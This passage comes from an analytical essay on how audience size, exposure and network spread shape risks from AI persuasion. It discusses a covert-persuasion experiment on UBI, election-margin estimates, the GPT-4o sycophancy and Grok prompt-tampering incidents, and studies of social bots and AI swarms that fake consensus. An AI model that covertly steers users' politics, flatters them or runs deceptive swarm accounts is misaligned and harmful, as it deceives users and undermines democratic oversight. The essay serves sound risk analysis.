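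The UBI results also differed by direction. People who had opposed UBI moved 0.057 SD towards it, while people who had supported it moved only 0.022 SD against it. This is because the covert assistant delivered less of the argument against UBI. Participants had an average of 1.8 conversations that mentioned UBI when their assistant opposed it, compared with 3.0 when their assistant favoured it. The remarks against UBI also often began by acknowledging its benefits. Supporters were not harder to persuade, since the open conversation moved them by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22.

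Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference in covert effects could be partly due to chance. But some positions are plausibly easier to slip into a conversation than others. It is more natural to bring up a proposal that might solve the user's problem than to object to a policy nobody has mentioned.

### How far the result extends

Several features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual. UBI has had supporters in both parties, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. Participants also had a financial reason to keep chatting, and the home page suggested topics that suited the hidden instruction.

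Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to be more persuasive or feed it biased sources. They also limited the assistant to brief remarks. Participants had used it for just four weeks, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. The experiment is good evidence about one cautious campaign on one issue, but it doesn't show the most a company could achieve with its own assistant.

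A company that pushed harder might drive users away. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased or was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 to 0.13 SD. They were also less willing to recommend it or continue using it, by about 0.11 SD. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent. But these people trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Because they were paid to use it, the experiment couldn't show whether real customers would leave.

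The company also has some control over exposure. After the researchers added the news story and the suggestions, the share of people who had encountered UBI almost doubled in three weeks. At the earlier pace, reaching the same share would have taken 11 more weeks. Two assistants with the same number of users could therefore expose very different numbers of people to a political message, if one only answers questions and the other puts news on its home page. A risk tier based only on the number of users would miss this difference.

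People do sometimes bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

These percentages can make exposure look rarer than it is, because each user has many conversations. On the study's platform, only 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterm elections, but that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people, or nearly one for every two participants. Some people probably had several and most had none. Mentions of UBI in 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of the covert group. The share of users who encounter a topic over a set period is therefore a better measure of reach than the share of conversations about it.

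The two steps in Zaller's model may also work against each other. Velez and colleagues expect politics to come up mostly with users who already care a great deal about it, and such people seldom change their views. If so, multiplying the average laboratory effect by the share of users who discuss politics would overstate the total effect. Voters who ask AI for help are an important exception, because they want an answer and may know nothing about a minor local race, even if they follow politics closely. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters were using AI to research their ballots and even to choose a candidate.

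### The 2026 campaigns

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms tried to get around the exposure problem by texting voters directly. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) described bots trained to sound like candidates, which could hold personalised text conversations with thousands of people at once. The bots also gathered information on what voters wanted, for use in later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns were using AI texting mainly to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

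People can receive a text they didn't ask for, but they still have to read it and reply. Some people in the texting industry told NPR that AI would be revolutionary, while others considered political texts limited and annoying whether or not AI wrote them.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a campaign contact they might receive. They varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would make the contact, and whether it was meant to inform or persuade. In both countries, people considered AI outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than human outreach. They also expected to trust the organisation behind it less and to avoid its future contacts more. Openly persuasive outreach got similarly poor ratings.

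Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that these reactions could limit how many people automated persuasion reaches. That is plausible, but the consistent penalty for AI didn't extend to people's stated willingness to take part. Participants also judged a description rather than deciding whether to answer a real message.

So far, there is little sign that any of this changed many votes. Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they are not. This is a good argument against very large effects, since someone would probably have noticed if campaigns could routinely shift a ballot measure by 21 points. It is a weak argument against small effects. Even a randomised experiment with 2,566 people couldn't distinguish a shift of 1 percentage point from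 zero, and such a shift would be harder still to detect in an election, which has no control group.

Other researchers also think that attention limits AI persuasion more than skill does. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even as AI use spreads, and that AI will do more to help weaker actors produce content than to make lasting changes in public opinion. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average.

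This is reassuring about a persuasive model that nobody uses, but less so about the few systems that already have people's attention. It strengthens the case for considering exposure when setting their risk tiers.

Outside groups can also try to use an assistant's existing audience. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reported that campaigns were learning to shape what chatbots tell voters about candidates. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, said candidates had "more control than they realize". If Haines is right, a campaign could reach voters when they ask for advice, without paying for the conversation or controlling the model.

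## When does a small effect on many people become a large risk?

Small effects on individuals add up to a large one only if most of them point the same way. If ten million people ask ten million different friends how to vote, the errors in the advice favour different parties and mostly cancel out. If they all ask the same AI model and it leans slightly towards one party, the errors add up. This is the best argument for counting users when setting risk tiers.

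### Errors that point one way

Suppose each of 10 million voters gets advice that changes their chance of voting for some party by 1 percentage point. If each voter has a different adviser, and each adviser is independently as likely to raise that chance as to lower it, the expected change in the party's vote is zero, with a typical deviation of 0.01 × √10,000,000, or about 32 votes. If one adviser pushes all the voters the same way, just as strongly, the expected change is 0.01 × 10,000,000, or 100,000 votes.

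Competition between models only partly reduces this risk. If several models have equal audiences and each leans in a random direction, the typical net change is 100,000 votes divided by the square root of the number of models. With four models, that is still 50,000 votes. Rival models may also lean the same way. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models trained to predict text favour its most common patterns, and that people then absorb these patterns into their own language and reasoning. If rivals share a slant because they learned from similar text, adding more of them won't cancel it.

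Strategic voting shows how this could work without any political bias. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of a council member, Nithya Raman. A friend might have given her the same advice, but if thousands of voters with the same aim had asked Claude, it might have recommended the same candidate to most of them.

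Models can also omit the same information from their answers to many people. States United examined nearly 1,000 AI responses to election questions in six states and found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its responses, and Google's AI in 55.6%. This omission favours no party, but it could cause many voters in one state to miss the same official information.

Newspapers and television networks also give large audiences a single slant. But conversations with popular assistants are private, so rivals and journalists can't easily check what the assistants tell people.

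### The threat model for the European Commission

Röttger and colleagues apply this reasoning to general-purpose models, whose small biases in ordinary use could add up across millions of users. Besides political bias and misinformation, they worry about social bias in areas that other parts of EU AI law don't cover, such as creative writing. They also describe cultural bias, for instance towards American norms, which could make societies more alike and serve less-represented groups less well.

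None of this requires a frontier model. Röttger and colleagues leave out general effects of AI, such as job losses, and models used in critical settings such as hospitals, where a few users could matter a great deal.

The paper defines risks from reach as those that would be absent if few people used the model. Some of its examples fit this definition better than others. Someone who gets poor service because a model knows little about their culture is worse off even if nobody else uses it. More users mean more people with the same problem. But a model can't make a society more uniform, or tilt an election, unless many people get similar answers. The case for counting users is stronger for these collective effects, because a test on individual users would miss them.

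The same distinction applies to the claim that such harms are already occurring. AI models have hundreds of millions of users, so at least one model has very probably repeated a stereotype to someone or misled them about climate change. It is much less certain that any model has changed what a society believes.

### Facebook's message to 61 million people

The best precedent for a tiny effect on each person adding up to a large total comes from Facebook. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, reported a trial on all US adults who opened the site on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million of them saw a box that encouraged them to vote, linked to polling places and had an "I Voted" button. It also showed the faces of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000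 saw the box without the faces, and 613,000 saw no box.

The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no box, with a standard error of 0.17 (a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.72). The box without faces had no measurable effect.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote. This is well below 234,000 (0.39% of 60 million) because they counted only users they could match to voting records. If the total scales with the effect, the confidence interval runs from about 9,000 to 110,000 extra voters.

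They attributed another 280,000 votes to the close friends of people who saw the message, but this figure is less certain. Each close friend who saw the message made a user 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, but chance could plausibly have produced an apparent effect of up to 0.174 percentage points. The researchers also chose an arbitrary cut-off for who counted as a close friend. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), a conference talk that also covered a 2012 trial, again found that strong social ties were important.

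The Facebook message encouraged everyone to vote and favoured no candidate. It could help a party only if that party's supporters were more likely to see it or respond to it. So it is a precedent for a small nudge changing real behaviour on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about whether an assistant could change which candidate people choose.

### A close election

Bond and colleagues pointed out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, less than 0.01% of the votes cast, and that Al Gore would have become president if he had won the state. A simple formula gives the change that a slanted assistant might make to such a margin:

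change in margin = 2 × voters who use the assistant × share who start on the other side × effect

The 2 is there because a voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

Suppose a state has 6 million voters, roughly Florida's turnout in 2000. About half of US adults use AI chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Suppose 1 million of the state's voters regularly use one assistant, and its owner quietly favours a candidate whom half of these users already support. The assistant probably won't sway those supporters much, since Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that bots had little effect on people who already agreed with them. That leaves 500,000 users who don't already support the candidate.

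In the eight-week field experiment, covert argument raised support for the intended side by about 1 percentage point. If the effect were the same here, the margin would change by 2 × 500,000 × 0.01, or 10,000 votes. That is almost 19 times Bush's margin in Florida, but only 0.17% of the votes in this invented state. It wouldn't change the winner of a race decided by a full percentage point.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Positive numbers in the table below favour the owner's candidate.

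| Assumption | Change in margin (votes) |
|---|---|
| Effect of 1 pp | +10,000 |
| Bottom of the 95% confidence interval (−1.6 pp) | −16,000 |
| Top of the 95% confidence interval (3.7 pp) | +37,000 |
| A rival about half as popular pushes the other way | +4,500 |
| Three rivals push the other way | −2,500 |
| All four assistants share the slant | +22,500 |
| Persuasion stops a month early and 60% of the effect fades | +4,000 |

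The confidence interval makes the largest difference, because it includes no effect and even a backlash that helps the other candidate. Velez and colleagues also had a more precise measure, the average shift of 0.034 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that shift would move about 1.4% of people across the middle, with an interval from roughly zero to 2.8%. The change in margin would then range from roughly zero to 28,000 votes.

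The table's figures for the rivals come from a Pew survey, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. It found that 44% of respondents had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. The calculation treats these as the relative sizes of separate audiences, although many people use several assistants and would hear more than one side. Rivals could reduce the risk a lot, but only if their slants happen to differ.

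A persuasive effect has less time to fade if the assistant keeps arguing until election day. People may also ask about politics most shortly before an election. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that the political share of conversations rose about 20% in states holding primaries in May. But only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

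The 1-point effect is probably too high for a well-known candidate. It came from an issue on which Velez and colleagues expected people to be easy to persuade, and Science News reported that bots in the US candidate experiment rarely changed how people planned to vote. An effect a tenth as large would still change the margin by 1,000 votes, nearly twice the gap in Florida.

About 8% of US adults seek election information from chatbots, far fewer than use them for other things (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In the invented state, that would be 480,000 voters, of whom 240,000 initially support the other side. About one in 900 of those 240,000 would have to switch to overturn a 537-vote margin. Even a small group of information-seekers could decide a close election, as Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026)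 argues, but in a race as close as Florida's, so could long queues at a few polling stations.

A national assistant is distinctive because it can influence every race at once, even if its owner doesn't know which will be close. Suppose the party it favours has a lead in each of 100 races that is equally likely to be anywhere from minus 10 to plus 10 percentage points. A shift of 0.17 points in every race would change the winner in 0.8 of them on average. This is a small effect for an assistant that reaches every race, but it could matter when control of a legislature depends on one seat.

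### One change for every user

The election example assumes that a company can quickly change what all its users hear. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

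OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy partly to a training change that rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't catch the update's sycophancy. None of them specifically tracked it, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but their approval is a poor safeguard against a model that is too agreeable. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

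Grok's "white genocide" claims the following month came from an even smaller change. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Grok kept inserting the claims for a few hours. Because it was replying publicly on X, people who hadn't asked it anything could also see them.

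xAI said that the change had bypassed its code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company promised to publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

Neither company reported how many people had changed their beliefs or behaviour, so the incidents are evidence only of exposure. Having many users on one system also helped, because enough people noticed the problems for the companies to fix them within hours or days, and the fix could reach everyone as quickly as the fault had. A milder slant might go unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a sensible rule for a company of its size.

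### Rare crises in a huge user base

A large user base also includes many people in rare and dangerous situations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency or of heavy emotional attachment to the chatbot. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. These figures imply the following weekly counts.

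| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. They also include false alarms, which OpenAI accepted to find more of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 10,000, that would add 80,000 people a week.

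These counts don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. As OpenAI says, mental-health symptoms and emotional distress exist in all societies, so any product with 800 million users will have many users in distress. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already unwell. To estimate what ChatGPT contributed, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it, or compare similar people who were randomly given different versions.

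The counts still help in judging how much a bad answer could matter. If the model responded badly to 1% of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, it would fail 12,000 people a week. A trial with 1,000 ordinary volunteers would include only one or two people showing those signs, so it could easily miss the problem. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations. In one set about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company warns that these rates don't represent ordinary use.

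A failure that would probably affect nobody in a small user base could affect thousands of people in a very large one, and some of them could die. Unlike the harm in the election example, this harm doesn't depend on everyone getting the same slant or on a close result.

### Benefits and undetectable effects

Wide use multiplies benefits too. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures. These voters answered in-depth questions about the measures better than those who used an ordinary digital guide. A popular assistant that did the same could leave millions of people better informed.

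The net effect also depends on what people would otherwise have read or watched. Someone who asks a slightly slanted assistant instead of watching a very partisan channel may end up with a more balanced view. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion.

These are good reasons not to measure harm by counting users. But a benefit to one person doesn't cancel a serious harm to another, and better-informed voters would still have reason to object if a company secretly tilted a close election.

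A harder objection is that the effects may be impossible to detect. Velez and colleagues would have needed about 37,000 participants, rather than 2,566, to reliably detect a 1-percentage-point shift in support for their hypothetical ballot measure. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) concluded that an experiment on how the effects of partisan media build up over several exposures would need an unrealistic number of respondents. Critics can fairly ask why a company should face extra duties because of an effect that nobody has found. But if ordinary studies are too small to detect the effect, their failure to find it isn't good evidence that it is absent.

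Companies with huge audiences can run much larger studies. Facebook withheld its message from about 1% of users and compared them with the rest. If a company withheld an update from 1% of an assistant's 1.2 billion weekly users, the comparison group would have 12 million people. Outside researchers can't do this without the company's help.

They can still look for the slant itself. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. A company trying to push users broadly to the left or right would have to change the chatbot's answers on many topics, giving auditors more chances to notice. An audit could have caught a slant like the one in the election example before anyone voted, although it can't measure how many people changed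 their minds.

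## Does it matter who is reached, and by how many accounts?

The election example counted all voters equally and assumed they didn't talk to each other. In practice, people pass messages on, so the final audience depends partly on who sees a message first. People also judge opinions by how many others seem to hold them, which gives an operator a reason to run hundreds of fake accounts instead of one.

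### How a message travels

A social network consists of accounts and the links between them, such as one account following another. A hub is an account with far more followers than most. A cluster is a group of accounts that mostly follow each other, like the fans of one football club.

Suppose some people see a post and each passes it on to an average of r new people, who then do the same. As long as r is below 1, the total is:

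people reached = first audience ÷ (1 − r)

With a first audience of 1,000, the post reaches 1,250 people if r is 0.2 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. Two audiences of the same size can therefore differ eightfold in final reach because one is better connected or more willing to share. If r is above 1, each round tends to be bigger than the last, and the post keeps spreading until it runs short of people who haven't seen it.

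Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, used computer simulations to study how ideas spread. Under most of the conditions they tried, large cascades depended on a critical mass of easily influenced people rather than on the few influential people who marketers have often assumed drive the process. According to Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced*, influential people sometimes had no measurable advantage. Their ideas did spread much further in a few networks, but those networks were uncommon and probably unlike real ones.

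Going by the formula, both views can be partly right. A hub with 100 times as many followers as an ordinary person has a first audience 100 times as large, but r stays the same because it depends on everyone who gets the message later. The hub keeps its hundredfold advantage if r is below 1. If r is above 1, the starting point matters much less, because an ordinary person's post can also reach most of the network unless it dies out early by chance.

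Some simulations do give influential accounts a large role. In *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling*, blocking the accounts that had caused the most sharing sharply reduced the spread. But the researchers chose those accounts after a first run had identified them. An operator who has to pick targets in advance would find it harder to identify the right ones.

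### When one contact isn't enough

News can spread after a single exposure, because repeating it takes little effort or risk. People may want to see several contacts join a strike or give up a medicine before they do so themselves. Researchers call the first pattern simple contagion and the second complex contagion, and the two can spread best in opposite kinds of network.

Suppose 1,000 people have four contacts each. In a clustered network, they stand in a circle and each person knows the nearest two people on each side. In a random network, each person's contacts can be anyone in the group. Two people who know each other start something new.

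| What it takes to join | Clustered network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| One contact who has joined | Everyone joins, in about 250 rounds | Most people join in about 6 rounds |
| Two contacts who have joined | Everyone joins, in about 500 rounds | Usually nobody else joins |

In the circle, the next person along knows both starters, and the person after that soon knows two people who have joined. In the random network, the two starters have only about a 1% chance of sharing another contact. Links to distant strangers therefore help news travel but do little to spread behaviour that needs reinforcement.

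Facebook's election message fits the idea of reinforcement, since it raised turnout only when it showed friends' faces. But the faces may simply have made the message more noticeable.

Ten fake accounts that all reach the same 1,000 people have the same reach as one account with that audience. The other nine may add little to the spread of simple news, but they could determine whether people adopt a behaviour that needs reinforcement, if people mistake the ten accounts for separate contacts.

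### Bots and low-credibility news

The best-known study of fake accounts' role in spreading false news covers the 2016 US election and its aftermath. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to 389,569 articles from 120 websites with a record of publishing misinformation. They estimated how automated each account was with Botometer, a machine-learning tool.

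The tool classed 6% of a random sample of the accounts as bots, but these accounts posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to the articles. It classed 33% of the most active spreaders as bots. Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared, and they tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that linked to the same false claim about illegal votes.

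People retweeted these articles from bots almost as often as from other people. As bots tweeted an article more, human tweets rose more than proportionally. Shao and colleagues interpret this as bots amplifying the articles, but articles that would have been popular anyway may have attracted both bots and people. Articles from fact-checking sites didn't show the same pattern, which is some evidence for amplification, though bots may have chosen different articles to promote.

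Shao and colleagues also tested what would happen if they removed accounts from a network of 227,363 that had shared or retweeted the articles. Removing the most influential accounts reduced the spread most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Bots may have helped get articles noticed, but people with large followings spread them further.

### Simulated attacks

Researchers can't ethically release thousands of fake accounts to study their effects, so they use simulations. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (2024), Truong, Lou and colleagues started with about 10,000 real Twitter accounts and the links between them, then added about 500 fake ones. At each step of the simulation, an account posts something new or reshares a message from its feed, which holds 15 messages. The account is more likely to reshare messages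 that are appealing, recent and already popular with the accounts it follows.

The fake accounts post only worthless content. Truong and colleagues compared the average quality of everything in real users' feeds on the same network with and without the fake accounts. They tested three tactics: infiltration (getting real users to follow the fake accounts), flooding (giving fake content more exposure) and deception (making it more appealing).

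| Tactic | Strongest setting | Quality compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | Each user has a 10% chance of following each fake account | Less than 50% |
| Flooding | Fake content gets 32 times the exposure of real content | Less than 70% |
| Deception | Every fake message has the maximum appeal | About 70% |
| All three | All of the above | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic, but the strongest infiltration they tested is extreme. With 500 fake accounts, each real user would follow about 50 of them, along with an average of 180 real accounts. The tests of flooding and deception assumed that each user had only a 1% chance of following any given fake account, and so would follow about five. The ranking therefore depends on whether an operator would find it easier to gain ten times as many followers or 32 times as much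 exposure.

Surprisingly, fake accounts in the simulation did less damage when they targeted users with many followers (hubs) than when they gained followers at random. The hubs' feeds filled up with bad content, but most other users saw less of it. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), which used an earlier version of the model, found this only above about 1% infiltration, the same point at which overall quality fell sharply. Below it, targeting hubs was slightly more harmful, especially when people mostly reshared posts instead of writing new ones. A campaign with few followers might therefore still gain something by targeting hubs.

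Both models assume simple contagion, and they measure what appears in people's feeds rather than what people believe. Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) modelled something closer to public opinion in *Are social bots a real threat?* Their simulation used the "spiral of silence", a theory that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. This silence makes the opposing view look more popular than it is, so more people who disagree with it stop speaking.

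In this model, the most central person in the network determined the final consensus 60% to 70% of the time. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2% to 4% of participants could tip the apparent consensus their way in two out of three cases, depending on their position and how densely people were connected. If the two sides start level, each would win about half the time without bots, so the bots would raise their side's chance of winning from about a half to two-thirds.

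A few bots can do this because people see only a small part of the network. If 11 of the 20 comments under a post oppose a policy and nine support it, three fake supporting comments are enough to reverse the apparent majority. Nobody's private opinion has to change, so in a secret ballot the people who kept quiet could still vote as they had intended.

### Concentrated audiences

Evidence from real campaigns is less alarming. Before the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 US users during the election campaign and examined the posts in their feeds. They estimated that at least 32 million Americans may have seen a post from these accounts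 over eight months.

However, 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. The totals imply that the other 90% averaged only about ten Russian posts each in their feeds over eight months. In the last month, respondents' feeds contained an average of four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the Russian campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

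Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes. They estimated that exposure changed support for Trump by −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78). Even an effect at the top of this range would not have decided Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points. About 21% of US adults used Twitter, so if 0.78% of them had switched from Clinton to Trump, the overall margin would have changed by about 0.33 points (2 × 0.21 × 0.78).

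This study was observational. It provides little evidence about the effects of heavy exposure, because 1% of the sample is only about 15 people. It also doesn't cover other platforms or the hacking of political opponents. Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign can succeed by provoking a reaction to the interference itself, for instance if people lose faith in elections after hearing about it.

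Most false news from ordinary Americans also came from very few accounts. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied 664,391 registered voters on Twitter during the 2020 election. Only 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the tweets that linked to fake news sites. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women.

About 5.2% of the voters followed at least one supersharer, and the average follower got nearly a quarter of their available fake news from these accounts. By comparison, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.4% of Americans on Twitter followed a Russian account in 2016. Both percentages are far below that in the simulation's strongest infiltration setting, where nearly every user follows dozens of fake accounts.

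Baribi-Bartov and colleagues classed at most 7.1% of the supersharers as bots. Most seemed to be people who repeatedly retweeted by hand. The result doesn't contradict the findings on bots in 2016, because the researchers had matched their accounts to voter records, which would have excluded most bots. But it shows that a small group can spread most of the false news in a large population without automation. The study didn't measure whether the supersharers' followers changed their minds.

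Concentration makes a campaign less likely to win over people on the other side, who rarely see its posts. But it may suit an operator who wants to stir up existing supporters, because members of a cluster can hear the same message from several contacts. *Opinion manipulation on Farsi Twitter* reports that fake accounts were most active in divisive political discussions, where they often started trending topics inside partisan echo chambers.

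### What AI agents could add

The Russian operation needed people to write posts and run accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could do much of this work. Their paper, published in *Science* in 2026, describes swarms of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight.

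Older bots mostly repeated messages or followed fixed schedules. That made them poor conversation partners and gave detection systems a pattern to look for, since independent people rarely behave so similarly. AI agents could write differently from each other, remember earlier conversations and spend months as members of a community before trying to influence it. They could also respond when someone challenged them, which scripted bots can't do well.

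The central worry is synthetic consensus, or false agreement among accounts that seem independent. People have good reason to listen when many others agree. Suppose five people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and all five people independently reach the same one, the chance that they are right is about 88%. If one operator writes all five opinions, they contain no more information than one. Someone who mistakes them for independent opinions will be much too confident.

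Swarms could make this mistake more common by placing different-sounding accounts in several communities, so that a view appears to have support across political divides. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say that this and the other harms may occur under some conditions, especially on platforms that reward engagement. Single chatbots have changed minds in experiments, but nobody has shown that a swarm can sustain a false consensus on a real platform and change what a community believes or does. Another version of the paper acknowledges that field experiments on online influence operations "still find modest, if any, attitude shifts".

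It isn't clear how much agents would help with the problems that limited the Russian campaign. They would make posts cheaper to produce and let operators adjust their approach faster. But thousands of new accounts would still start without followers and compete with the same news organisations and politicians for attention. Agents might make friends more successfully than old bots did, which would matter a lot if infiltration is as important as the simulations suggest.

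Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also expect that swarms could run millions of small tests to find the most effective messages. The size of the audience would limit this. To reliably tell whether a change raises a post's click rate from 2% to 2.2%, an operator would need to show each of two versions about 80,000 times. A million such tests would take about 160 billion views. Operators can detect larger differences with fewer views, but clicks are still an unreliable guide to whether anyone has changed their mind.

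### How far deployment has got

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on Africa, offers a more exact, testable definition of a malicious swarm. A swarm consists of several AI-enabled agents that keep partly persistent identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to feedback and pursue an influence goal together with some autonomy. Having many accounts is not enough to meet this definition. A thousand accounts that repost one office's messages on a schedule are not a swarm, even if AI wrote the messages.

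They place AI influence campaigns on a ladder with four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages | Run the campaign |
| Coordinated personas | Helps many accounts keep distinct identities | Direct most of the activity |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions | Supervise less |
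| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate goals | Have little continuing involvement |

There is good evidence that AI-assisted campaigns take place. In Ethiopia, former officials and pro-government accounts have spread AI-generated images, videos and music that promote the country's ambition to gain Red Sea access. A report describes an AI-assisted pro-government network on X in Rwanda. In another state-backed campaign, AI use coincided with a rise in the number of articles, and a survey experiment found no loss of credibility.

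Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they call the top level of the ladder speculative. Small models on ordinary computers can write short political messages in the voice of a given persona, but researchers haven't tested them in real coordinated campaigns. The messages are also only part of what a campaign costs.

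A lack of evidence is less reassuring here than it would be for most technologies, because a good swarm would be hard to recognise. But operators also have practical reasons to keep people involved, since local staff understand the politics, speak languages that models handle poorly and may already have trusted accounts. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues therefore expect mixed teams of people and AI to appear before autonomous swarms. Ethiopia's government already organises a "media army" and paid influencers, who could use AI to produce more without giving up control.

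Africa also shows why a small audience can matter. The paper cites an estimate that 36% of people in the United Nations telecommunications agency's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio is still the most widely used source of news in a recent survey of 38 countries. A swarm would reach few people directly, but they would include many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders who pass information on to everyone else.

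When a false claim reaches a radio talk show, listeners may be unable to tell that it started with suspicious accounts, and an online correction may never reach them. Intermediaries can also stop a claim by checking it or ignoring it. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues accept that limited internet access restricts a swarm's influence as well as concentrating it. How much gets through depends on the intermediaries, and the paper doesn't measure this.

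### Could an AI system have a network score?

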